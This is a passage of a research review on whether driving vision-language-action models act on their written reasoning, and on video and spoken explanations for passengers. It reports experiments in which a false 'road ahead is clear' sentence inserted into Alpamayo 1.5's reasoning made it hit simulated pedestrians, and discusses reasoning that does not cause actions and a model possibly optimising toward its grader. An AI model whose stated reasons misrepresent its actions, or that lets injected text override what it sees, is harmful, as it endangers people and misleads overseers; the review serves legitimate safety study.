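A sentence telling the car to accelerate did not reliably change how far it travelled on the city street. It did help on a suburban street, where Alpamayo 1.5 tended to get stuck because its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. The car failed to finish this route in all four attempts with its own text, but finished every time when that text was replaced with "the road ahead is clear".

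The researchers then put real obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting the sentence about a clear road. Without the false sentence, the car always stopped. They ran each version four times:

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false sentence |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the images when an obstacle is inconspicuous, but not when it dominates the view. The contrast between the results for pedestrians and the stopped car supports this, though a car differs from a pedestrian in more than size. The results for the two pedestrian positions differ by only one crash, which could easily be chance.

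ORION learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, whereas Alpamayo learned from real streets and had never encountered CARLA's artificial images. Licensing restrictions kept the researchers from using familiar ones. Alpamayo may have gotten less from these images than usual, which would give the text more influence. The researchers therefore treat the sizes of all Alpamayo's effects as upper limits, though they expect the direction of the effects to hold. On a real street, Alpamayo might well have stopped for the pedestrian.

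### Separating meaning from wording

ORION's response to shuffled words shows why it isn't enough to edit a text and watch the path move. A model may react to any change in wording, including one that leaves the meaning alone. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, an October 2026 study by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, corrects for this. The researchers tested the same three models and AutoVLA on recordings of real driving. For each scene they edited the model's text, measured how far the planned path moved, and subtracted how far it moved when they merely paraphrased the text:

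Δ(s) = D(a_edited, a_original) − D(a_paraphrased, a_original)

Here, s is the scene, a is the path the model plans with each version of the text, and D is the average distance between two paths. If changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moves the path by 0.9 metres, but paraphrasing "nudge left" moves it by 0.3 metres, then the change in meaning accounts for only 0.6 metres.

For scale, the researchers also blanked out each model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table shows each edit's average effect as a percentage of that distance, calculated from the paper's figures. The ORION and first AutoVLA columns use the DriveLM dataset, and the others use NVIDIA's recordings.

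| Change to the text | ORION | AutoVLA (DriveLM) | AutoVLA (NVIDIA) | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 7% | 19% | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 8% | 17% | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert the decision from another scene | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | −1% | 8% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 4% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 18% |

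ORION and AutoVLA reacted more when their text was removed than when its meaning was changed. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning.

In the first row, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence moved the path no further than a paraphrase did. A wrong sentence moved it considerably further. So the sentence can change what the car does, but the car doesn't seem to depend on it. This would make sense if the images and the sentence usually support the same action. Removing the sentence would then change nothing, just as a car stopped for both a pedestrian and a red light would still stop if only one were there. On an ordinary drive, an accurate sentence may therefore make little difference to the path.

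D also measures how far a path moved but not in which direction, so a decision rewritten to "turn right" would score just as highly if it moved the path left instead. The Uber study did record direction, and found that Alpamayo 1.5's plans got shorter when the text described braking and longer when it described accelerating.

### Left or right?

Manalu and colleagues also checked, without editing anything, whether a model's text agreed with its planned path. For scenes where the text committed the model to moving left or right, they compared that direction with the side on which the path ended.

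| Model and recordings | Stated side matched the path |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA (NVIDIA) | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. This is surprising for Alpamayo 1.5, because NVIDIA trained it specifically to match its words to its actions.

Bends in the road may explain part of it. The paper judges the side from where the path ends and describes no correction for the shape of the road. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which at 10 metres per second (22 miles an hour) is 64 metres. On a bend of radius R, a car that stays in its lane for a distance L ends up to one side by roughly

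L² / 2R

On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, this is 64² / 1,000, or about 4.1 metres. In the paper's examples, Alpamayo's text often describes a nudge around a stopped truck or some barricades, which might move the car half a metre sideways. A car that nudges right on a road bending left would still end up well to the left, so its path would count as contradicting its text even though it made the nudge described. The car may also have passed the truck and returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the path, in which case the endpoint wouldn't show the nudge.

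Junction turns are much easier to detect this way. AutoVLA receives driving instructions, and on DriveLM its "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of its scenes were turns. If so, the test was easier for AutoVLA. Measuring each path's sideways distance from the lane centre as the car passes the obstacle would be fairer to both models. Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that AutoVLA's text matches its turns, but rather weak evidence that Alpamayo's text doesn't match its nudges.

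In the editing test, AutoVLA's path changed only modestly when the researchers changed the meaning of its text, so its high score doesn't show that the text controls the steering either. As with ORION, the text and path may match mainly because the same inputs produce both.

### Do the studies disagree?

Nguyen and colleagues describe the link between Alpamayo 1.5's text and its actions as strong, while Manalu and colleagues describe the link in the models they tested as weak. Yet they rank the models they both tested in much the same way. Both found that ORION's path doesn't follow the meaning of its text, that Alpamayo 1.5's path does respond to the meaning of its text, and that Alpamayo 1 falls somewhere in between.

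Much of the difference arises because Manalu and colleagues compare a change of one sentence with the loss of every camera, which leaves a model with little information about where the road is. A fifth of that effect can still be an important change. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. Manalu and colleagues also measured single plans, while the 20 metres in the Uber study built up over many plans with the same false sentence in each. On average, both studies found effects of well under a metre on a single plan, though they measured them differently.

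The scenes differ too. Uber's false obstacles appeared on an empty road in an unfamiliar simulator, where the images gave the model little else to respond to. KAIST used real streets in the format that Alpamayo was built for. The Uber study also examined only speed, while KAIST's worst result for Alpamayo concerns steering. A model may well follow its text more closely when it brakes than when it steers, because "stop" specifies most of what the car has to do, while "nudge left" doesn't specify the distance or timing, which the model has to get from the images.

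Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report a result that is harder to reconcile with either study. In a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with five incompatible texts, including one for emergency braking and one for a left turn. The car's path did not change, even when they hid both the images and the car's recent motion, leaving the text as the main source of information.

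This experiment covered only one scene, so it can't outweigh the hundreds in the KAIST study. The inserted text had no effect even without images, which would also happen if the text never reached the part of the model that generates the path. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's internal states with and without the insertion, but the description of the one-scene experiment mentions no such check.

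### Driving well without the reasons

Other evidence comes from changing a model's training data. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained their own driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background information supplied as text. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary, planning could stay strong without the reasoning or even the images, but got worse without the background information. Song and colleagues propose a *reasoning–planning decoupling hypothesis*, which holds that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

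A model can plan without using images of the road because driving is repetitive over a few seconds. A car that has been braking for the last second will probably brake for the next one. Li, Tian and colleagues also found in *Drive-R1* that such models learn to rely on the history they receive, and achieve seemingly strong planning results without really understanding the images. If a model slows because it was already slowing, the explanation "because a pedestrian is crossing" does not give the real reason, even when a pedestrian is there.

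Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models can show whether learning to write reasons improves planning, but not whether a particular finished model, in a particular scene, acts on what it has just written. A model that could have learned to drive without reasons might still use the ones it writes, and Alpamayo 1.5's response to false sentences suggests that some models do.

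Reasons can also improve a model's driving without being the ones it acts on. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning "functional" but not faithful. They compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's text fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version planned the more accurate path. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text improved too. But it also improved in scenes where neither text fitted, and in some where the older text was better, so better stated reasons don't explain those improvements.

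Chembu and colleagues looked for a link across 13 models, ten of them built for driving. They asked the models to distinguish objects that affect the car now from objects that could soon affect it and objects that are merely in view. At a green light, for example, the light affects the car now, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would affect it if they stepped out, and a parked car off to the side is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Most of the driving models were worse at dismissing irrelevant objects than at recognising relevant ones.

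Across 13 models, scores on these questions had almost no correlation with trajectory accuracy (r = −0.1). This is only limited evidence that stated reasons don't determine what the car does, because with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares abilities between models, and a model that is mediocre at both tasks could still base its trajectories on the reasons it states.

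The same study tested whether models would change their planned path for a hypothetical change to the scene, such as a red light. ORION planned essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. The best model, WiseAD, adapted appropriately in 48.7% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 16.8%. But the images still showed the original scene, so a model may fail this test because it gives more weight to its camera images than to a hypothetical remark about a red light, which would be desirable on the road.

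### Can training strengthen the link?

Developers can reply that a weak link between the text and the trajectory is a fault of particular models, which training can fix. NVIDIA rewards its models when the two agree. Both editing studies found that Alpamayo 1.5, which had this kind of training, depends more on its text than the released version of Alpamayo 1, which did not. In the KAIST study, negating the decision had 3% as much effect as blanking the cameras for Alpamayo 1, and 18% as much for Alpamayo 1.5. In Uber's study, the false stopped car shortened the two-second plan by 0.07 metres in the older model and 0.39 metres in the newer one.

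The comparison is promising, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in this last stage of training, while Nguyen and colleagues note that the newer one also has a stronger language model and learned from more data. Isolating the effect would require training one model with the reward and an otherwise identical one without it, then editing the text of both. The best evidence that training can create dependence is still Commit2Drive, whose planner learned from several trajectories for the same images and then followed whatever decision the researchers forced on it.

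Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for more than matching its words to its actions. They trained a program called Pinocchio to check five links in each answer: whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path carries out both the decision and the justification. They then used the results of these checks as a reward. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of the resulting model's answers, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for matching human-style reasoning and 43.4% for one rewarded only for its trajectory. The Pinocchio-rewarded model's average path error was 4.32 metres, slightly higher than the trajectory-only model's 4.17 metres.

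Google's Gemini model produced both the labels used to train Pinocchio and the final scores, so the new model may partly have learned to produce output that Gemini scores highly. However, Gemini's judgments matched the majority judgment of human annotators in about 90% of cases.

The researchers also had Gemini add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. Their model's reasoning and path both responded properly, and for the same cause, in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement. If each model had one attempt per scene, their model succeeded in five scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in three.

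Foutter and colleagues say that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. A model could write text that passes all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. They also trained a version by swapping its reasoning and testing the effect, which comes closer to rewarding a path that depends on the text. This version did no better on consistency than the trajectory-only model (43.9%). Consistency doesn't measure dependence, so we don't know whether its path depended more on its text.

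Training for agreement may also narrow a model's reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 answered only 36.9% of the questions in CausalDriveBench correctly, 33.7 percentage points fewer than the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues matched it with. They suspect that the agreement reward confined its reasoning to explanations of typical driving. This remains a hypothesis because they compared only three reward designs and retrained none of the models. The score is also below chance, so trouble with the answer format or a tendency to repeat one answer could have contributed.

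The more serious drawback is that if a car's text influences its driving, false text can lead it to act wrongly. If the text has no effect on the path, a false sentence can't cause the car to hit a pedestrian, but the text can't reliably explain the car's actions either. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting invented content before it reaches the part of the model that generates the path, or limiting how far the text can influence decisions that affect safety. Such a limit would make the explanation less reliable when the text and the images conflict. The car would stop for the pedestrian at the kerb while its text described a clear road, though engineers could see the contradiction and investigate it.

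### The decision or the reason?

Even for Alpamayo 1.5, these experiments mostly show that the *decision* in the text influences the path. In the Uber study, one false sentence named a pedestrian and the other a stationary car. Both began with "Stop" and shortened the two-second plan by similar amounts (0.35 and 0.39 metres). Every KAIST edit that changed the meaning also changed the decision. As with GRAVA, the rest of the text may have no influence on the path.

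Researchers could test whether the stated factor affects what the car does by keeping the decision the same and changing the factor. "Stop for the pedestrian at the crosswalk" and "stop for the red light at the junction beyond it" should make a car stop in different places. If it stopped in the same place both times, changing the factor in the text would have had no effect on where it stopped.

The factor could still have influenced the path through the images, and only changing the scene can reveal that. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase objects that the models had named in their reasoning, in 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They discarded edits that left traces, such as the glare of a tail light, and had each model write new reasoning and plan a new path. The new text no longer cited the missing object, but the path did not always follow the new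 decision. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed roughly the same.

The researchers reached these conclusions by inspecting the results. They don't report how often the text didn't match the path, or how far the paths moved when an object disappeared. The second figure would be the most direct evidence of whether a stated factor really affected the path.

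## How can video serve as the explanation?

Researchers use video in explanations for two purposes. Some show people clips of a machine in action, so that viewers learn what it tends to do and what it is trying to achieve. People outside a laboratory can watch a car drive, though few will ever see a test that erases a pedestrian from its camera images to check whether it braked for her. Other researchers build systems that answer questions about a video and point to the parts that support the answer.

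A clip of a car braking records what the car did, so nobody has to write a reason that could turn out to be false. Instead, the viewer has to infer the reason and may get it wrong, and someone has to choose which clips to show.

### Choosing which moments to show

An hour of driving may contain only ten interesting seconds. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe a way of finding them with numbers that the machine already uses to choose its actions. Many programs trained by reinforcement learning estimate how much reward they can expect in future if they take a particular action in a particular situation. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, the importance of the situation is

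I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum cover all the actions available. A situation is important if the choice of action makes a big difference. Here are some invented values for a car that can either keep its speed or brake:

| | Woman on the crosswalk | Empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −90 | 10 |
| Brake | 8 | 7 |
| Importance | 98 | 3 |

HIGHLIGHTS runs many simulations, keeps the highest-scoring moments, and adds what happened just before and after each one. For a self-driving car, it would show the crosswalk and leave out the empty road. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 time steps each, including ten steps after the chosen moment.

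The formula works less well if one of the actions is always terrible. Suppose the car can also swerve off the road, with a value of −100 in both places. The importance of the crosswalk rises to 108 and that of the empty road to 110, so the clip of the empty road ranks higher. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Comparing the best action with the second best would fix this example, but if the car could also brake slightly harder, the gap at the crosswalk would almost disappear.

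A more serious problem is that the importance scores come from the machine whose behaviour people want to judge. If a car has never learned that hitting pedestrians is bad, it will give braking and keeping its speed similar values at the crosswalk. HIGHLIGHTS would then leave out the clip people most need to see. Amir and Amir note that agents that perform poorly may not recognise the situations people would consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

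### Can viewers pick the better agent?

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for different lengths of time and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent should play for them. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some consisted of random clips, and some showed only the start of the agent's play.

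The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start. The opening clips misled viewers most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and viewers thought it was about to get caught. Someone who judged a self-driving car by its first few minutes on the road could make a similar mistake.

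HIGHLIGHTS can also fill a summary with near-copies of one situation, such as five crosswalks. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old moment only if the new one is more important. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant helped them distinguish the two weaker agents but made no reliable difference for the other pairs. Several viewers mentioned that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary showed the weakest agent getting caught.

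These experiments show that well-chosen clips help people pick the better player. They don't test whether viewers understood why an agent acted as it did. The clips may not even show which agent is better, because agents of very different ability may act alike in situations both consider important, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out. Its method, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for situations where two agents would do different things.

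Researchers have also laid heat maps over the clips to show what the agent attended to. However, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), an earlier user study found the maps less helpful. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already questioned whether heat maps usefully explain the behaviour of such agents at all. Bar charts of the rewards the agent expects have done better. Amitai and colleagues report that adding these to HIGHLIGHTS clips, as in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), improved people's performance compared with the clips alone.

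### The road not taken

A clip of a car changing lanes doesn't show what it gave up by leaving its old lane. Amitai and colleagues' own method, COViz, adds this to the video. At each step of a simulated drive, it does the following:

1. It finds the agent's preferred action and its second-best action.
2. It makes the agent take the second-best action once, then lets it drive as it normally would for seven steps.
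3. It returns to the original moment and continues with the preferred action.
4. It draws both results in one clip. The car follows its real path, while a red rectangle starts around it and moves away along the path it rejected.

The rejected path comes from the agent's own ranking of its options and its own way of driving, so it is a better guide to the agent than an alternative an onlooker made up, at least inside the simulator.

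COViz originally had trouble choosing which moments to show. When the researchers picked those with a large gap between action values, the agent tended to correct the forced action immediately, and the two paths looked almost the same. They therefore compared where the paths ended:

importance = |V(end of the chosen path) − V(end of the rejected path)|

Here V is the agent's estimate of the reward it will receive from that point on. Even with this measure, forcing a single action may not lead to a very different outcome, and Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work.

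The COViz studies used three agents that drove on a simulated highway and had different priorities. One, for example, got 8 points for driving fast, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenarios for each agent, then answered questions about which of two rewards the agent prioritized. The explanation was either COViz, a bar chart of the agent's expected rewards from its action, or both together. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three.

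| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Bar chart | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and bar chart | 64% | 63% |

The combination did much better than either explanation alone. However, the bar chart that accompanied COViz covered both the chosen and rejected actions, while the chart on its own covered only the chosen one. People who saw both explanations had extra figures to compare, which may account for some of the improvement. In the second study, the combination also always came last, when participants had the most practice.

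The other scores are hard to judge. If the questions offered only two answers, people who guessed would be right half the time, and COViz alone would be worse than guessing. The paper reports that both COViz and the bar chart beat guessing, which is possible only if the questions offered another answer, such as "equally".

People's opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, though it produced the fewest correct answers, and 26 ranked the combination last. In the first study, people who saw only the clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating and did worst on the questions, although the differences in satisfaction could have been due to chance.

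### Video of events that never happened

COViz needs a simulator in which the agent can try the other action. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, could remove this need. World models for driving can output their predictions as realistic video. Such a model could take a real car's camera footage from just before it braked and show the passenger what might have happened if the car had kept its speed.

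The generated video shows only what the world model predicted, though it may look like evidence of what the car predicted. In the earlier example, the car slowed for the van without detecting the woman behind it. The video might show her stepping out and the car narrowly missing her. The passenger would then conclude that the car had slowed to avoid her, as they would from the false caption, and would probably find the video harder to doubt. The video might instead show an empty crosswalk, which would make the braking look pointless even though caution was justified.

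The video would be closer to an introspective explanation if the car used the same world model to plan. Then the model's prediction of a collision could be why the car decided not to drive on. The video might still include details that had no effect on the decision, such as the colour of the woman's coat, and the planner might have considered many other predictions that the passenger never sees.

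Generated scenes are easier to trust when researchers feed them back into the driving system and check how it responds, as OCTET does with still images. The generator then has to produce a realistic street, but it doesn't have to model the world the same way the car does.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) generates versions of a game screen in which an agent would choose a different action. The researchers deliberately kept one agent, which plays Space Invaders, from seeing its own laser cannon. Even when they asked for screens that would lead to the opposite action, the generated images left the cannon where it was. A viewer might suspect from this that the cannon's position doesn't influence the agent, but the generator might just be bad at repositioning the cannon. To be more certain, the viewer would need to move the cannon and run the agent again.

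Researchers are also starting to use world models to explain agents' actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) aims to help people who aren't AI experts find out what in an agent's surroundings led to an unexpected action. Its agent gathers ingredients in a modified version of the game Crafter. Testing whether generated video helps people find the cause is more useful than asking whether it looks convincing, since good generated video looks convincing even when it doesn't show the agent's reasons.

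### Explaining an answer about a video

Systems that recognise activities in a video have a different job. They have to explain why they think something happened in it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested a system that answers questions about cooking videos, such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" It works as follows:

1. A neural network looks at each frame separately and decides which of 28 labels apply. These are actions, objects and locations, such as "cut", "orange" and "plate".
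2. A second model, which uses probabilities, corrects the labels by taking the order of the frames into account. If a hand briefly hides the orange and the network drops the label, this model can work out that the orange is probably still there.
3. The system splits the question into an action, an object and a location, then searches for the stretches of video most likely to contain all three.
4. It answers yes or no and marks the relevant segments under the video's progress bar. For each segment, it also shows a probability for every component and the three most likely combinations.

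Suppose the probabilities for one segment are 0.95 for "cut", 0.90 for "plate" and 0.40 for "orange" (invented figures). The viewer can tell that the system is unsure about "orange", click on the segment, and see that the person is cutting a lemon.

This explanation is partly introspective, because the probabilities come from the model that answers the question. But they don't show why the neural network labelled something an orange, just as a robot's explanation may go back only as far as "I observed the green can".

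To test whether the explanations helped, the researchers divided about 160 people into four groups. Each person answered 20 questions about the videos. One group had no help from the system, and another saw only its answers, which were right 16 times out of 20. A third group also saw its explanations. The last group saw explanations produced for other questions, so the marked segments and components didn't match the questions they were answering.

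The system's answers alone didn't reliably improve people's performance. People who saw the correct explanations were faster and made fewer mistakes than those who had only the answers or no help. People who saw the mismatched explanations made more mistakes than those who saw no explanations. They also rejected the system's answers more often, even though the answers were the same for everyone. Nourani and colleagues think the poor explanations made people distrust the system and answer hastily.

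A bad explanation can therefore be worse than none, but the mismatched explanations were implausible as well as unfaithful. Anyone who clicked on a marked segment could see that it had little to do with the question. The false caption about the pedestrian fits its video, so it might instead make people trust the system more, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### First impressions

The group's next experiment varied the order in which people see a system succeed and fail. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, gave 110 students 30 videos from an imaginary restaurant kitchen and asked them whether the staff followed certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could search the videos for any action, object and location. The system recognised some things well, including carrots, and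 others badly, including pineapples. Half of the rules involved its strengths and half its weaknesses. Some students started with the strengths and others with the weaknesses, and about half of each group saw explanations.

Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Explanations didn't reliably change either result.

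Explanations made the students more confident when predicting whether the system would match a particular frame to a search, but not more accurate. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

Explanations reduced mistakes in the 2020 experiment but not in this one, perhaps because the tasks were quite different. In the earlier experiment, each question was about one video, and a marked segment could show people where the evidence was. In this one, the students had to combine the results of several searches across 30 videos, and an explanation of one result couldn't show them what the system had missed elsewhere. They still found the marked segments more helpful than the probabilities or the lists of combinations.

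The order of clips could matter for driving too. If a summary opened with a car handling five crosswalks perfectly, viewers might be slow to revise their good opinion of it when it later struggled with roadworks. HIGHLIGHTS selects which clips to include, but a company could still put the flattering ones first.

An activity recogniser could also mark the seconds of dashcam footage in which a pedestrian was near the crosswalk, but the marked footage would explain the recogniser's answer, not the car's decision to brake.

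### A clip or a sentence?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared video directly with words and pictures. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal from a still image of the game and an explanation. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

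| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and a chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence giving its next action | 28.7% |
| Heat map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

People who watched the video did best by a wide margin. Those who saw the heat maps did slightly worse than chance, and their most common answer for every goal was wrong. They apparently assumed that an agent focused on one part of the screen had the goal a person looking there would have.

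This doesn't prove that video is better than words in general. The video showed a series of actions, while the sentence gave only the next one, and it is hard to tell from a single left turn whether an agent's goal is to eat a dot or avoid a ghost. A sentence like "It is heading for the energy pill so that it can eat the ghosts" would reveal the goal immediately. The text about expected rewards did cover the future, but people had to work out which goal would produce those rewards. Half of them identified the goal of the agent that was trying to lose a life, because its rewards were the only negative ones.

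Even with video, people often confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, they identified it correctly only about 40% of the time and often thought the agent was pursuing pills and ghosts. An agent eating dots passes the pills anyway, so a short clip may fit both goals.

A driving clip has the same strengths and weaknesses. It shows how hard the car braked, how close it came to the woman and how long it waited, details that would take several sentences to describe. But it also shows the van, the crosswalk, the parked cars and the weather without indicating which of them mattered, so the clip could look the same whether the car slowed for the woman or for the van.

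More clips can help if they are the right ones. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites research in which people learned to anticipate a machine's actions after enough examples, although some behaviour remained hard to predict. To separate the effect of the van from that of the woman, a viewer would need one clip showing the van without the woman and another showing the woman without the van. HIGHLIGHTS isn't designed to choose that pair, because it scores each moment by how much is at stake, not by which explanation it would rule out.

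*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that finds videos of an agent in situations the viewer describes. In what appears to have been a small study, people looking for an agent's faults did better with ASQ-IT than with HIGHLIGHTS videos, and were more willing to revise their first ideas about what was wrong. An engineer could use a similar tool to check a car's stated reasons. If the car's explanation was that it had slowed for a pedestrian, the engineer could ask for every clip with a parked van at an empty crosswalk and see whether the car slowed there too. If it did, the engineer would still have to rule out other causes, such as a wet road or a lower speed limit, because real drives rarely differ in only one respect.

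## What should a passenger be told, when, and does it help?

A passenger has a few seconds to take in an explanation and may be looking at a phone when it comes, while an engineer can spend days searching through recordings of a car's driving.

An early experiment suggests that the message people like best isn't always the one that helps them most. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked by itself when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. A voice warned three of the four groups about the braking. One group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and the third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

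Students who heard the reason, with or without the action, rated the car higher on qualities such as intelligence and reliability. Those who heard only the action ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both. Hearing both led to the safest driving but left drivers in the worst mood, though the size of the effect on mood is unclear because the paper's printed averages contradict its description of the scale. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, while hearing the action and the reason together gives them too much to process at once.

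According to the paper's abstract, "Obstacle ahead" also improved driving. In the detailed results, though, this reason helped only when drivers also heard the action, and on its own it made no difference compared with silence. The messages had no reliable effect on the other five measures of safe driving, which included collisions.

Passengers in a robotaxi don't have to steer, so studies of them rely mostly on their opinions, which can concern comfort, trust or understanding. *Comfort* is how at ease a passenger feels, and *trust* is how willing they are to rely on the car. *Understanding* is knowing why the car acts as it does, and a good test of it is whether the passenger can predict what the car will do next. Trust is *calibrated* if it is high where the car drives well and low where it doesn't. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations should calibrate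 trust rather than simply raise it.

### How much should the car say?

Wang's later dissertation, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested 39 drivers in a simulator and found a conflict similar to Koo's. The drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. Slower responses matter in a car that can hand control back to its driver. For a robotaxi passenger, the main drawback of a longer message is the interruption.

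The conflict may be avoidable. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) concludes that well-designed explanations helped drivers understand unexpected situations and judge the car's behaviour accurately, which led to more trust. Trust gained this way is closer to calibrated trust than trust gained from a pleasant voice.

The kind of explanation may matter as much as the amount. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, cites a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations, which explain why the car did one thing and not another, improved understanding the most. When people rated written explanations of driving, they rated counterfactuals somewhat lower, but people can learn from an explanation even if they prefer a different one.

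Designers also have to decide how specific the car's explanations should be. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a virtual-reality study that compares vague and specific spoken explanations to examine whether passengers benefit from ones specific enough to expose the car's errors. If a car stops because its software has mistaken a rubbish bin for a person, "stopping for an obstruction" would sound fine to the passenger, but "stopping for a pedestrian" would reveal the mistake. A company that cares only about passengers' comfort has a reason to choose the vague explanation, but the specific one gives passengers more information about when to rely on the car.

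### Before or after the car acts?

In *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, one by Haspiel and colleagues and one by Du and colleagues, which found that explanations do more for trust if they come before the action. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, made the stronger claim that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much".

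Even early explanations don't always help. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reviews four earlier studies of explanations during driving and notes that the explanations have not always made people trust the car more or prefer it.

An explanation in advance also lets the passenger check it against what the car does, a benefit that a trust score doesn't measure. If a car announces that it will slow for a pedestrian and then keeps its speed, the passenger learns that something is wrong. An explanation given after the car has slowed can't be tested this way, because it can be chosen to fit what the car did.

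Advance notice also takes time. In an example from DBusiness, a car is alerted to an accident ahead and can tell the passenger before it takes another route. When a child runs into the road, there is no time for a warning. "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes about two seconds to say, and at 30 miles an hour a car covers about 27 metres in that time. A car that brakes as soon as it should will start braking before the passenger has heard the reason. Even when there is time for an announcement, the plan may change afterwards, as it often did with the driving model Commit2Drive.

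### Every manoeuvre, or only some?

A car could explain every action, or only those the passenger is likely to wonder about. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was for 1,103 driving video clips. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), the study found that people want explanations mainly in emergencies and near-crashes.

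Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested passengers in real vehicles on real roads rather than people watching clips. They used mixed reality to show passengers what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both. The displays either stayed on or appeared only in risky situations.

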